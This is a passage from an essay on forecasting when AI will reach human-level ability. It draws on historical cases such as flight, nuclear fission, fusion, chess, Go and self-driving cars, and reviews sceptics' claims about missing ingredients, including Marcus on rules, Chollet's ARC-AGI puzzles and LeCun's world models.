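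Samuel Langley's attempts at flight are close to a controlled comparison with the Wrights'. Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department and an engine that weighed about the same as the Wrights' but had more than four times the power. His aircraft fell into the Potomac twice in late 1903, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. So by then a better engine could not make up for poor control. Engine weight had been a real limit earlier, though. George Cayley had sketched a fixed-wing aircraft in 1799, when no engine could have lifted it. Light enough engines arrived about a century later, a few years before the missing idea about control.

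The date an idea arrived also depends on which event counts as its arrival. The best flight of December 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and American Heritage dates the first practical aeroplane, which could circle and stay up for half an hour, to October 1905. The Wright brothers then stopped flying until 1908, when the public first saw them fly. Smithsonian Magazine quotes Orville recalling that almost no one believed in flight until they had seen it. A forecaster relying on public evidence could have claimed until 1908 that the key idea was still missing, five years after it had been found.

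### The chain reaction

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone expecting power from "the transformation of these atoms" was "talking moonshine". He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. A proton that hit an atom released more energy than it carried, but nearly all of them missed, so the method could never have produced as much energy as it used. Newspapers left out this context, and a cable in the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had put an end to hopes of releasing "the mighty energy of nature" at all. In the fuller wording, which Today in Science History takes from *The Times*, Rutherford fairly judged one method, but readers took him to be judging every possible method.

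Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of a different method that same month. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb* quotes his account of realising, as he crossed a street, what would happen "if we could find an element which is split by neutrons" and gives off two neutrons for each one it absorbs. Each split would cause two more, so the reaction would sustain itself. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before.

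Szilard had specified the missing ingredient exactly, but he still couldn't find it. OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office, says he wrongly suspected beryllium and found little support for a large research project. In December 1938 he wrote to give up his patent on the idea. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. According to Szilard's *Reminiscences*, he sent a telegram on 26 January 1939 to get the patent back.

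The person who understood the problem best became more pessimistic just as two chemists were solving it. The necessary equipment had existed since at least 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons. They almost certainly split it, but thought they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but nobody followed up on her suggestion.

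Even after physicists knew about fission, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", by which he meant 10%, according to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A team led by Fermi produced one in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The four years between the discovery of fission and that chain reaction were spent mostly on engineering, since the reactor needed hundreds of tonnes of very pure graphite and tens of tonnes of uranium.

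*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* uses flight and nuclear weapons to argue that people can foresee an invention without being able to date it. Yudkowsky adds that in both cases people were saying two years beforehand that it would take 50 years. Wilbur Wright did say that about flight, but the claim poorly describes expert opinion about the bomb, because two years before 1945 the United States was already building it. Experts could not have dated the bomb in 1937, before fission was discovered, but by 1943 they could do so fairly well. Their forecasts improved a lot once the missing discovery had been made and the remaining work was mostly industrial.

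### Fusion

Fusion is the standard example of a technology that always seems a few decades away. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference in Geneva, predicted that somebody would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. The first experiment to get more energy out of fusion fuel than went into it took place in December 2022, when the National Ignition Facility in California produced 3.15 megajoules from a laser pulse of 2.05 megajoules. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid to make that pulse, and no power station runs on fusion yet.

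In 1955 nobody knew how hard it would be to confine a hot, electrically charged gas in a magnetic field, so some ideas really were missing. Soviet physicists supplied an important one with the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic container whose results impressed the rest of the world in 1968. After that, researchers had a good trend to extend. The standard measure of progress toward fusion, which multiplies the density of the gas, its temperature and the time it holds its heat, rose more than a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s.

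Then it nearly stopped rising, mainly because the next step needed a much larger machine. Governments agreed in 2006 to build one, called ITER, and planned to start it up in 2016, but research is now planned to begin in 2034. A forecaster who had extended the curve would have been badly wrong, for reasons that had little to do with a missing idea.

A 1976 forecast of fusion power by US planners holds up better than Bhabha's because it gave a separate date for each of several budgets. The planners expected a demonstration plant in about 1990 under the largest budget, but thought one might never be built under the smallest. Later budgets fell below even the smallest option. The planners may still have been too hopeful about the physics, but they did not promise fusion by 1990 regardless of funding. AI forecasts that assume continued growth in computing should likewise be read as conditional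 on that growth.

### McCarthy, chess and Go

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, argued for decades that human-level AI needed ideas nobody had yet. In 1974 he wrote that nobody could estimate how far off it was, because it almost certainly needed conceptual breakthroughs first. In later slides, he answered the question of when it would arrive with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He thought that neither computers a thousand times faster nor bigger neural networks would be enough.

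Unlike many people who make this argument, McCarthy did not conclude that AGI was far away. His range is more informative than it sounds, because spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale gives a median of 50 years and a 30% chance of AGI within 20 years. He was too dismissive of bigger neural networks, given what they have done since. But the largest networks have mostly been transformers, and the transformer was a new idea, so his defenders can claim he was partly right that new ideas were needed.

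McCarthy's 1974 remarks on games are a better test, because they identify what particular programs lacked. The best chess programs then had a tournament rating of about 1750, well short of the 2200 needed for a master, and had hardly improved in several years. He thought that choosing which moves to consider mattered more than the rules for judging positions. He guessed that the next big improvement would come from programs that recognised familiar patterns and looked for moves relevant to them, as people do.

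The improvement came from searching more positions. Chess 4.0, which McCarthy named as probably the best program of 1974, had already given up trying to pick out promising moves and instead examined every legal move to a fixed depth. Around 1980 Ken Thompson, of Bell Labs, played versions of his program Belle against one another and found that looking one move further ahead (counting each player's move separately) added roughly 200 rating points. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. The alpha-beta method, which skips moves that cannot affect the result, reduces the cost of each extra move of depth to at best about √35, or six times as much computing. The gap between 1750 and 2200 was therefore worth

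450 ÷ 200 ≈ 2.25 extra moves, or 6²·²⁵ ≈ 56 times as much computing.

The chess computer Belle reached master level in 1983. IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine up to 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

So McCarthy was wrong to think that chess needed human-like pattern recognition. Ideas such as alpha-beta still mattered. By his estimate, a program without it might look at a million positions to learn what it could have learned from a thousand. But programmers had alpha-beta by the end of the 1950s, and afterwards they mainly needed faster machines. Pattern recognition made chess programs much stronger when neural networks supplied it in the late 2010s, but by then the programs had been beating every human for years.

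Optimists' predictions were no more accurate. In 1957 Herbert Simon, another founder of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion in a match. Simon and his colleagues also thought that a successful chess machine would reveal something central about human thought, but Deep Blue did not. Because the goal impressed people, they assumed that reaching it would require an impressive method.

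McCarthy reported in 1974 that the best Go program could not beat a complete beginner. He blamed missing mechanisms, above all the ability to recognise parts of a position and judge them separately. More searching helped much less in Go than in chess, because Go has far more legal moves and nobody could write a good rule for judging who was ahead. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut suggested that it might take another hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, guessed ten years, but said he did not like making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

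Coulom had invented one of AlphaGo's main components, a search method that judges a move by playing out many possible continuations. He published it in 2006, and it took Go programs from weak to strong amateur level. DeepMind combined this search with neural networks trained on millions of positions from human games and then on games of self-play, which let the program estimate who was winning. DeepMind also spent far more on computing than the academics and hobbyists who had written most Go programs. Coulom could have foreseen the search, and perhaps the networks, but he would have found it hard to guess that a rich company would take an interest.

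McCarthy was right that Go programs lacked a key ability, but at least partly wrong about its form. AlphaGo's networks learned to judge whole positions, and nobody gave the program an explicit method for dividing the board into parts and judging each one.

### Neural networks and the transformer

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that neural networks with a single trainable layer cannot learn some simple functions. Networks with several layers could represent those functions, but nobody had a good way to train them, and Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the work to them would be fruitless. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error so that the connection can be adjusted. Others had described the method in the 1970s. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues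 had used it to train a network to read handwritten digits.

For more than twenty years after the missing idea arrived, most AI researchers did not find it especially useful. In 2012 AlexNet, a network of the same general kind as LeCun's, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It learned from 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics chips made for video games. Neither the pictures nor the chips were available in 1989.

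In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to separate the effect of later ideas from that of more data and larger networks. He rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network, which had taken three days to train, and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. He then added improvements from the intervening 33 years while keeping the same data and a similar size of network, which cut the error rate by about 60%. To go much further he needed more data and a larger network. The later ideas helped a good deal on this small problem, but they would not have been enough to build AlexNet in 1989.

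The history of neural networks shows how hard it is to put a date on a missing idea. A sceptic who said in 1980 that they needed a training method was right, and the method arrived in 1986. But a forecaster who then declared the obstacle gone would have been about 25 years early.

The hardware for the transformer was ready before the idea. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) notes that the best translation systems already used attention, which lets a network draw directly on any part of a sentence, but combined it with components that worked through the sentence in order. The transformer kept attention and dropped the sequential components, so a computer could process a whole sentence at once during training. The transformer set a record for English-to-French translation after 3.5 days of training on eight chips. Any large technology company could have afforded a run of that size in 2015.

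Sholto Douglas argues that the transformer could have come two years earlier. Patel notes that researchers already saw attention as a way to make training more parallel and to carry information across long sequences. *You Could've Invented Transformers*, a 2025 proposal by the writer Gwern, makes a related case by calling for a tutorial that would rebuild the transformer one logical step at a time from the simplest language models, because existing tutorials make the design seem to come from nowhere.

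Hindsight makes both arguments look stronger than they are. A tutorial contains only the steps that worked, but a researcher in 2015 had dozens of other plausible steps to try. Two years is a reasonable guess for how long the transformer's parts existed before anyone combined them. The whole wait was 61 years if counted from the founding of AI as a field in 1956, but under three if counted from the first use of attention in translation in 2014.

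A two-year delay in an idea may also delay its results by less than two years. Chips kept improving before the transformer was invented, so researchers could quickly put it to use with the computing power already available. The transformer's advantage also grew with scale, so not having it in 2015 slowed progress far less than not having it in 2023 would have.

### Self-driving cars

In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something computers would struggle to do. They found it hard to imagine anyone writing down the rules a driver follows. That year the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across 142 miles of desert, and the best covered about seven. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. By 2010 Google's test cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with a person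 ready to take over.

Optimists about self-driving cars now had the stronger case, but they expected progress too soon. In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. In October 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, which did not happen. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020.

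Levy and Murnane were right that nobody would write down the rules, but engineers got round the problem by having programs learn from data. What held the cars back after that was reliability in rare situations, along with the difficulty of demonstrating it. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the distance is

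−ln(0.05) ÷ 1.09 × 100 million ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years, even if the first car built were perfect.

The lesson from self-driving cars is more about milestones than about missing ideas. A car that can handle 99% of journeys makes an impressive demonstration but is useless as a driverless taxi. METR's time horizons use success rates of 50% or 80%, which may be good enough for code that somebody can test and rerun. For work in which one failure would be very damaging, forecasters have to estimate how long the last small gains in reliability will take. The history of self-driving cars suggests they can take most of a decade.

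### How often technology jumps

All these cases are stories, and a forecaster would rather have a count. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, went looking for technologies that had suddenly leapt ahead of their own trends. The method in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, was to measure each leap in years of ordinary progress:

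years early = (new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value

A measure that stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year would take 100 years to reach 800 at that rate. If it reached 800 in 5 years, it would be 95 years early.

| AI Impacts' findings | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Trends examined | 38 |
| Trends with at least one jump of 10 years or more | 20 |
| Trends with at least one jump of 100 years or more | 15 |
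| All jumps of 10 years or more | 88 |
| Of these, jumps of 100 years or more | 39 |
| Events that caused a clear jump of 100 years or more | 10 |

The last row has the strictest criterion. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counts an event only if it clearly added more progress than another century of the previous trend would have. Nuclear weapons jumped about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in energy released per unit of weight, but they did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar, so whether they count as a leap depends on the measure.

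Famous inventions often did not cause a jump in measured progress equal to even ten years at the earlier rate. Penicillin caused no such jump in the trend of US deaths from syphilis, and no program caused one in the ratings of the best chess computers between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet did not cause one either, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with. Other inventions had a delayed effect. The Wrights flew in 1903, but aircraft did not raise the top speed for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic until 1919, when the first non-stop flight put that speed 351 years ahead of its trend. Someone relying only on that measure would have dated the breakthrough 16 years late.

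Some of the leaps came from decisions to spend more money. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about 400 years ahead of one version of the trend in ship size, is hard to attribute to a missing idea. AlphaGo's surprise was also partly due to higher spending.

AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the table does not give a base rate for technology in general. AI Impacts calls its frequencies a loose upper bound. According to its methods page, AI Impacts (2019), the search began with about ninety suggestions, many from people answering questions on Facebook and Quora. This method favors well-known inventions, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, over forgotten ones.

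The study also counts only progress that came sooner than the trend implied, whereas the missing-ingredient objection is that progress will come later. A trend that flattened for fifty years because nobody had the next idea would count as having no jumps.

The study includes superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. One missing idea in that field came long before anyone expected it, and another, needed to reach room temperature at ordinary pressure, has not been found. From 1986 new ceramic materials raised the highest temperature at which anything superconducts, with one jump equal to 26 years of progress at the earlier rate and another equal to 140. AI Impacts finds that the record's growth rate rose from 0.41 degrees a year to 5.7. The record stood at about 133 kelvin in 1993. At 5.7 degrees a year it would have reached room temperature in about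 2021, but at ordinary pressure it barely moved for three decades.

### What a handful of famous cases can support

Some of the expected dates in the first table were too late and others were too early. Wilbur Wright thought flight would take 25 times as long as it did, and Coulom's estimate for Go was about five times too long. Brin expected a wait about five-eighths as long as the real one, and Simon expected chess to take a quarter of the time it took. Bhabha's estimate for fusion was less than a third of the real wait, and the error is still growing if the goal is a power station. These errors give a forecaster good reason to use a wide range, but no clear reason to move its centre earlier or later.

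Forecasters can't use these cases to decide how wide their range should be, because the cases are famous for their errors. People quote Wilbur Wright's 1901 prediction that flight was 50 years away because he flew two years later. Few would repeat a 50-year prediction that proved right. The best-known cases also tend to involve sceptics who were quickly proved wrong, which makes trend forecasters look better, and enthusiasts who missed memorable deadlines, which makes sceptics look better.

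The largest gap in the record is the ideas that nobody found. Most failed searches end when the money runs out or the researchers move to something else, and they leave nothing for a historian to count. Superconductors are an exception because physicists had a number to record every year. A list of missing ideas that somebody eventually found will therefore make such ideas look easier to find than they are.

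Some of the dates are also less reliable than they look. Wilbur's figure of 50 years comes from a speech he gave in 1908, after he had become famous, and a biography that Orville authorised gives it as a thousand years. Moravec's dates for AI are more useful because he published them. A forecaster needs a schedule that somebody wrote down beforehand, with the conditions it depended on, to say that something came early or late.

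A fairer sample would start from a list of supposed missing ingredients, drawn up before anyone knew the answers, and follow every item on it. McCarthy's remarks of 1974 come close to such a list. He thought chess needed pattern recognition, but chess programs surpassed people without it. He was right that Go needed a better way to judge positions, but the solution was not the one he described. He also complained that teaching a program a new trick meant rewriting it in several places, whereas a chess player can be told about a new tactic. People can now explain a tactic to a language model in a sentence. That took about half a century and came from training large networks on text, whereas McCarthy had thought AI most needed progress in representing facts about the world.

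Three items are too few to estimate a rate. But McCarthy knew as much about AI as anyone at the time, and he was better at noticing what programs couldn't do than at saying how to fix it. So forecasters should give more weight to a sceptic's report that AI fails at something than to the sceptic's account of what idea is missing.

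## What sceptics say is missing, and how their claims have fared

Forecasters can check the claims of today's sceptics more strictly than McCarthy's, because several of these sceptics have published tests alongside their claims. The best-known claims are that neural networks can't really reason, lack a model of the world, and stop learning when training ends. In surveys, many AI researchers share similar doubts. For each claimed gap, a forecaster needs to know whether scale alone closed it, whether closing it took a new idea, or whether it is still open.

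### Rules that work on any input

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, was criticising neural networks' reasoning long before language models became popular. His book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) describes a simple network trained to copy binary numbers. It sees only even numbers in training, which all end in 0, and is then given an odd one. The network copies every digit except the last, which it turns into a 0. A person who saw the same examples would work out the rule "output equals input" and apply it to any number. The network learns each output digit separately, and training only pushes the connections to the last digit toward producing 0.

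Marcus concluded that a mind needs rules that apply to any value of a variable, as the rules of algebra do. He proposed combining neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns, with symbolic systems that have such rules built in, an approach called neurosymbolic AI.

Early language models fitted his diagnosis well. In 2020 OpenAI found that GPT-3 got almost every two-digit addition right, but only 80% of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. Someone who knows how to carry a digit doesn't get that much worse with each extra column.

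As Patel recounts, models still could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems in a high-school mathematics competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Early in 2026 they were solving open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though perhaps ones that few people had tried. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a 1970s question about networks of points and lines. In the autumn an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November.

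So AI no longer fails in the way Marcus pointed to, at least in mathematics. Ord's objection is about a different ability. In an essay that Patel quotes, Ord sees "very little evidence that [AI systems] can ask powerful questions" or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI must then have solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. That is a good reply for milestones that consist mostly of well-posed problems, as Patel thinks AI research does, but a weaker one for milestones that require AI to decide which problems are worth posing.

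### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, made a related argument and attached a test to it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he separated skill from intelligence. A developer can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so skill is a poor guide to how a system will cope with a task nobody prepared it for. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In a much simplified form, his measure is the average, over many tasks, of

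difficulty of generalising ÷ (built-in knowledge + experience)

By this measure, a program that needs millions of games to master Go isn't very intelligent, however well it ends up playing.

His test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. In 2024 Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which has since run a yearly contest. ARC Prize (2024) called the first contest a "crazy $1M experiment" to test whether AGI needs new ideas.

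Most of the earlier scores below come from the foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The 2024 score is from The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, and the December 2026 scores are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Contest winner, a brute-force search through programs | about 20% |
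| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3-preview | over 75% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best general-purpose model | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Chollet was right that larger models would not be enough. Developers enlarged their language models enormously between 2019 and 2024 but made little progress on his puzzles. According to the foundation, even the base models of March 2026, which answer without first reasoning at length, did badly on ARC-AGI-1.

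Chollet was less perceptive about where the answer would come from. In 2024 he complained that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing everyone into language models, a remark that *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated this October. Before the end of 2024, an OpenAI language model trained to reason had passed 75% on his test.

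ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules more complicated, so people need about five minutes per puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of moves an AI makes with the number people needed when they first saw the game, so an AI that tries moves at random scores badly. People can solve every game, but in March the best models scored below 1%, even though they could already win olympiad medals.

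Part of that failure came from the software that connects the model to the game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes, keeping the model's earlier reasoning and compressing long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The software still made a difference in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. With software that preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, the same model scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels.

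ARC Prize sensibly uses the standard software to compare companies fairly. But a forecaster who wants to know what AI can do should use the higher figure, because developers can give their products a memory.

AI took about five years to master the first test, 21 months for the second and less than six months for the third. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet thinks progress has been twice as fast as he predicted and now expects AGI sooner.

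Some of the speed probably came from practice on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the standard numbering of ARC's colours, although nobody had mentioned ARC or the numbering. The foundation infers that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. It suspects that developers had models invent, solve and check millions of similar puzzles, either to do well on the test or as a side effect of other training. A model with that much practice needs to adapt much less. This explanation is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, because its designers made the hidden games different from the published ones.

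If models' flaws share a source, models should keep doing badly on their first attempts at each new kind of test, even as their scores on older tests climb. The score of 0.51% in March looked like strong evidence for a shared source. That evidence looks weaker now that better memory has raised scores so much without any change to the models. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require a new idea, in early 2027. The first scores will be more useful to forecasters than later ones.

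### Symbols after all?

Marcus had spent nearly a decade campaigning for symbolic models of the world, and GPT-6 Astra's method on these games was almost what he had been recommending. ARC Prize found that it turned each unfamiliar game into compact logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to plan its moves. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating".

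He has some right to say so. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, made the symbols compulsory. Their software, Schema, has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan inside it. On the published games GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% without Schema and 95.35% with it, and nobody changed the model's weights. (Schema gave the model a second attempt at the games it did badly on, which accounts for some of the gain.)

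But Marcus had expected engineers to build the symbolic part, and mostly they didn't. Instead, the network learned to write rules and programs from text and practice, and ordinary computers ran the programs. Entirely symbolic systems are still far behind. The one described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) uses no neural network and scored 13.33% on the published ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the winning neural system from 2025, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone, which supports the case for hybrids. The system described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), built around an openly available language model, scored 87.22% on the same contest.

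So Marcus was right about which function networks lacked but at least partly wrong about the mechanism, much as McCarthy was about Go. Marcus now thinks the main question is how robust the new ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

At the end of 2024 he also made a bet on this with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, who wins if AI can do eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. In September Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. That is becoming hard to maintain for at least two: learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Others, such as writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, are much further from what ARC-AGI measures.

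### Was reinforcement learning the missing idea?

Reasoning models brought most of this progress, and both camps cite them as evidence for their view. Sceptics say language models lacked something that researchers had to invent. Trend forecasters answer that developers kept the same kind of network and trained it a bit differently.

The training is simple. A model attempts a problem many times, reasoning at length before each answer, and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts slightly more likely. Nobody shows the model how to reason. The model produced the successful attempts before it was trained on them, so it's fair to ask whether it learned anything new.

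In 2025 Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. With one attempt, the models trained to reason did better than their base models. With hundreds, the base models caught up or did better. A base model that solves a problem 1% of the time will solve it at least once in 256 attempts with probability

1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92%

On this evidence, reinforcement learning had mostly made rare successes common, which supports the trend forecasters.

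On long problems, though, making success common can amount to a new ability. LeCun gave the relevant arithmetic in 2023 as an argument against language models. If each step of an answer has a chance e of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance that n steps all go right is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, it completes a thousand steps correctly about once in 23,000 attempts. At 0.1%, it succeeds 37% of the time. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore makes success more than 8,000 times as likely, and someone who saw only the results for the whole task would think the model had suddenly gained a new ability. LeCun took the error rate as more or less fixed. Reasoning models reduced it, and they also learned to notice mistakes and go back, so they could recover from more of their errors.

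The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* report calls reasoning at the time of answering "the key innovation", and the persistent failure of base models on ARC-AGI-1 is good evidence that scale would not have been enough in any reasonable time. A forecaster should therefore count this as a case where an ingredient was missing. It was a modest one, though, since reinforcement learning was decades old and researchers had known since 2022 that language models answer better when they write out their steps. The first reasoning model followed in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable one four months later, which suggests that several groups could have come up with the idea. The missing ingredient was closer to what Demski had in mind than to Benson-Tilsen's rare insights.

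Progress since then seems to have come from many sources. Frieder attributes the contest scores to many complementary choices about design and training rather than to any single component. Similarly, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous contest, reports that contestants commonly used a loop in which a system proposes a solution, gets feedback and revises it, but built these loops in very different ways.

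The foundation still thinks reasoning models fall short of AGI. It says they work well only where the base model already knows the subject and answers can be checked exactly, whereas human reasoning is not bound by what people know. This exaggerates the difference, because most people fail an abstract logic puzzle about which cards to turn over but easily solve the same puzzle when it concerns which drinkers' ages to check. Still, the need for exact checking does limit what the mathematical results can show about messier work.

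### What LeCun thinks text leaves out

LeCun's main objection concerns what language models learn from. An agent has to predict what each of its possible actions would do, and LeCun thinks that it must learn this by watching the world. Text leaves out most of what everybody already knows about objects. He compares the amounts of data. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and its optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second:

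16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, and hardly any of it is in that text.

The comparison is striking but proves little. One moment of vision is nearly the same as the next, so most of the bytes are redundant. And people born blind learn how objects behave from much less data.

LeCun's argument about method is better. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because there are only about a hundred thousand, but nobody can list the possible next frames of a video. When a glass hits the floor, a model that has to predict every pixel has to predict where each splinter will go, and the prediction with the smallest average error is a blur.

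His alternative, which he proposed in 2022, is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a summary of what comes next instead of the picture itself. An encoder E turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, and does the same for the later scene y. A predictor P then tries to get from the first list to the second, taking into account any action a. Training reduces

error = distance between P(E(x), a) and E(y)

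Because the error compares summaries, the encoder can leave out the position of every splinter and keep the fact that the glass broke. But an encoder that gives every scene the same summary would make predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Researchers prevent this by, for example, computing E(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, or penalising summaries that don't vary enough.

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and founded AMI Labs to pursue this idea, with a reported $1 billion in its first round of funding. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July he still considered language models useful but unable to lead to real intelligence. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese-language survey of competing approaches, places him among the more moderate advocates of world models because he regards them as only one key part of a complete system.

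### An elastic term

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took a similar position before most of this money arrived. In *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (Mitchell, 2023), she wrote that AI seemed to lack "rich internal models of the world", which people use to predict the results of actions and to imagine what might have happened instead. She still thinks such models matter, but 蒋 reports that by 2026 she was complaining that "world model" had become a label for everything AI lacks, and that nobody had settled what such a model should contain.

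She has a point, because people now use "world model" for very different things. The term covers Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates virtual scenes that a user can explore for a few minutes, and the part of an agent that predicts the results of the agent's actions. The notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote about ARC's games are also world models by any ordinary definition. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says AI has used them "since the 1950s". LeCun, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio all consider world models essential, according to Quanta Magazine, but their agreement is of little use to a forecaster unless they mean the same thing by the term.

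For a while, good evidence suggested that models trained on sequences could give right answers without a coherent picture of the world. In 2024 researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. It could plan sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour, because it had not learned a proper map. Video generators made similar mistakes. Scientific American's *The next AI revolution could start with world models* describes a generated video in which a dog runs behind a love seat and loses its collar, and the love seat then becomes a sofa.

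ARC-AGI-3 shows that language models can now build an accurate model of a world they have never seen, provided that the world is a small grid that changes only when the player acts. Its designers deliberately kept perception easy. This might matter because, as The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* explains, people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper but can't sweep a floor that way.

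### Robots and pictures

LeCun's question about the table was a poor test, since GPT-3.5 could soon answer it. He also often asks why no machine can learn to drive in about 20 hours, as a teenager does, which is a better test. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but only after millions of miles on the road, so machines still fall short by this standard.

The most complete public demonstration of JEPA is V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025. Meta's researchers hid parts of the frames in more than a million hours of video and trained the system to predict summaries of the hidden parts. They then added only 62 hours of robot video. To move an object, the robot compared possible actions and chose the one whose predicted result was closest to a picture of the goal. It successfully picked up and placed unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time in settings it had not seen before. That is impressive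 for so little robot data, but the tasks were short and simple. 蒋 notes that nobody has yet clearly shown that the summaries contain enough information for an agent to plan in an open-ended environment.

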